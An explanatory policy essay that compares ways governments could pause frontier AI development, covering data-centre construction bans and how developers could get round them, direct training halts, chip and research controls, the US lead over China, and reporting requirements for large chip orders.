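The construction of a data centre is easier to see than a payment. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to halt the building of AI data centres in the United States, but it has not become law.

Detection would be the strong point of any such halt, since large building sites show up in satellite images and permit records. If the rule applied only above a certain size, though, developers could build several smaller sites or convert old factories. They could also put new chips into existing buildings. If computing per watt continues to grow 1.6 times a year, replacing all the chips in a building gives

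1.6³ ≈ 4.1

times as much computing after three years with no increase in power. Meanwhile the largest existing sites could go on training models, and American companies could build new ones abroad.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe broad bans on new data centres as "poorly-reasoned policy measures" that could follow a political backlash against AI. They want any rule to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A general construction ban would do poorly on both counts, because it would stop a data centre meant to serve hospitals but let a company train a dangerous model in one it already has. But many opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, water or noise, which a construction ban addresses directly.

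A ban on data centres could still support a pause aimed at something else. Fithian and Holliday discussed with Nautilus how such bans might help their pause. One plausible way is that inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. But if chip factories kept running, companies could store the chips or ship them abroad, and the stock of chips would keep growing.

### Matching the object to the aim

For a halt of weeks or a few months, governments would do best to stop training directly, because ending chip production would have almost no effect on existing data centres in that time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring companies to use all their computing capacity to serve outside customers. Besides stopping training, this would keep developers from running experiments or using their best models for their own research.

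An order to serve customers at full capacity would be the wrong rule if the danger came from a model that already existed, because it would spread that model's use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would then have to concentrate on controlling inference, since controls on training would come too late.

The United States could probably halt briefly on its own without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. It therefore argues that a slowdown is less likely to end the American lead than many people think. But the analysis covers partial restrictions and delayed releases, and a complete halt would shrink the lead faster.

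A halt of several years needs controls on chips, because the stock of hardware would otherwise keep growing, and on research, because further advances may eventually make a small hidden fleet of chips enough for a banned run. Governments would still have to ban large runs from the first day, because existing chips would remain in use for years. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary.

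If governments only want advance warning, they can require companies to report large chip orders, new data centres and long-term computing contracts instead of banning anything. Spending and construction usually come months before a training run, and the reports would not need to establish whether the chips will train a model or serve customers. These reports would not reveal a new method that makes existing chips much more productive. To learn of that in time, governments would need reports from inside the companies, including on how much of their research is already done by AI models.
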